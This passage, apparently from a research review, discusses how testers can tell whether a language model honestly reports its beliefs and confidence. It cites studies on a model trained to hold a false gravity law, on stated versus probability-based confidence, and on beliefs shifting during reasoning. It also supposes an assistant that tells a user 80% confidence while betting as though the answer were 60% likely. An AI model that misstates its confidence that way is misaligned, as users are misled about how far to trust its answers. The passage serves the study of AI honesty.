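All these methods assume that the assistant has a belief to find. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither answer is obviously the model's real belief.

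Confidence can be divided in the same way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence calculated from the probabilities models gave to their answers. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. If an assistant's answer probabilities suggest 60% and it states 80%, it may be exaggerating, or it may be accurately reporting a separate judgment that also guides its behaviour.

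Beliefs may also change within a conversation. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then continued from that point in several separate copies and measured the copies' beliefs. Beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so a model can believe something different after thinking about a question than it did before. But a larger version of Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning. The stability of a belief seems to depend on the model and the task.

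A tester therefore has to specify whose belief a report should match, and when. If an assistant assigns an explanation a 60% probability before reasoning and 80% afterwards, both reports can be honest. The case for dishonesty is stronger if, at the same point in a conversation, the assistant bets as though the explanation were 60% likely but tells the user 80%. Even then, the tester needs a reason to treat the bet, rather than the statement, as the measure of the assistant's belief.
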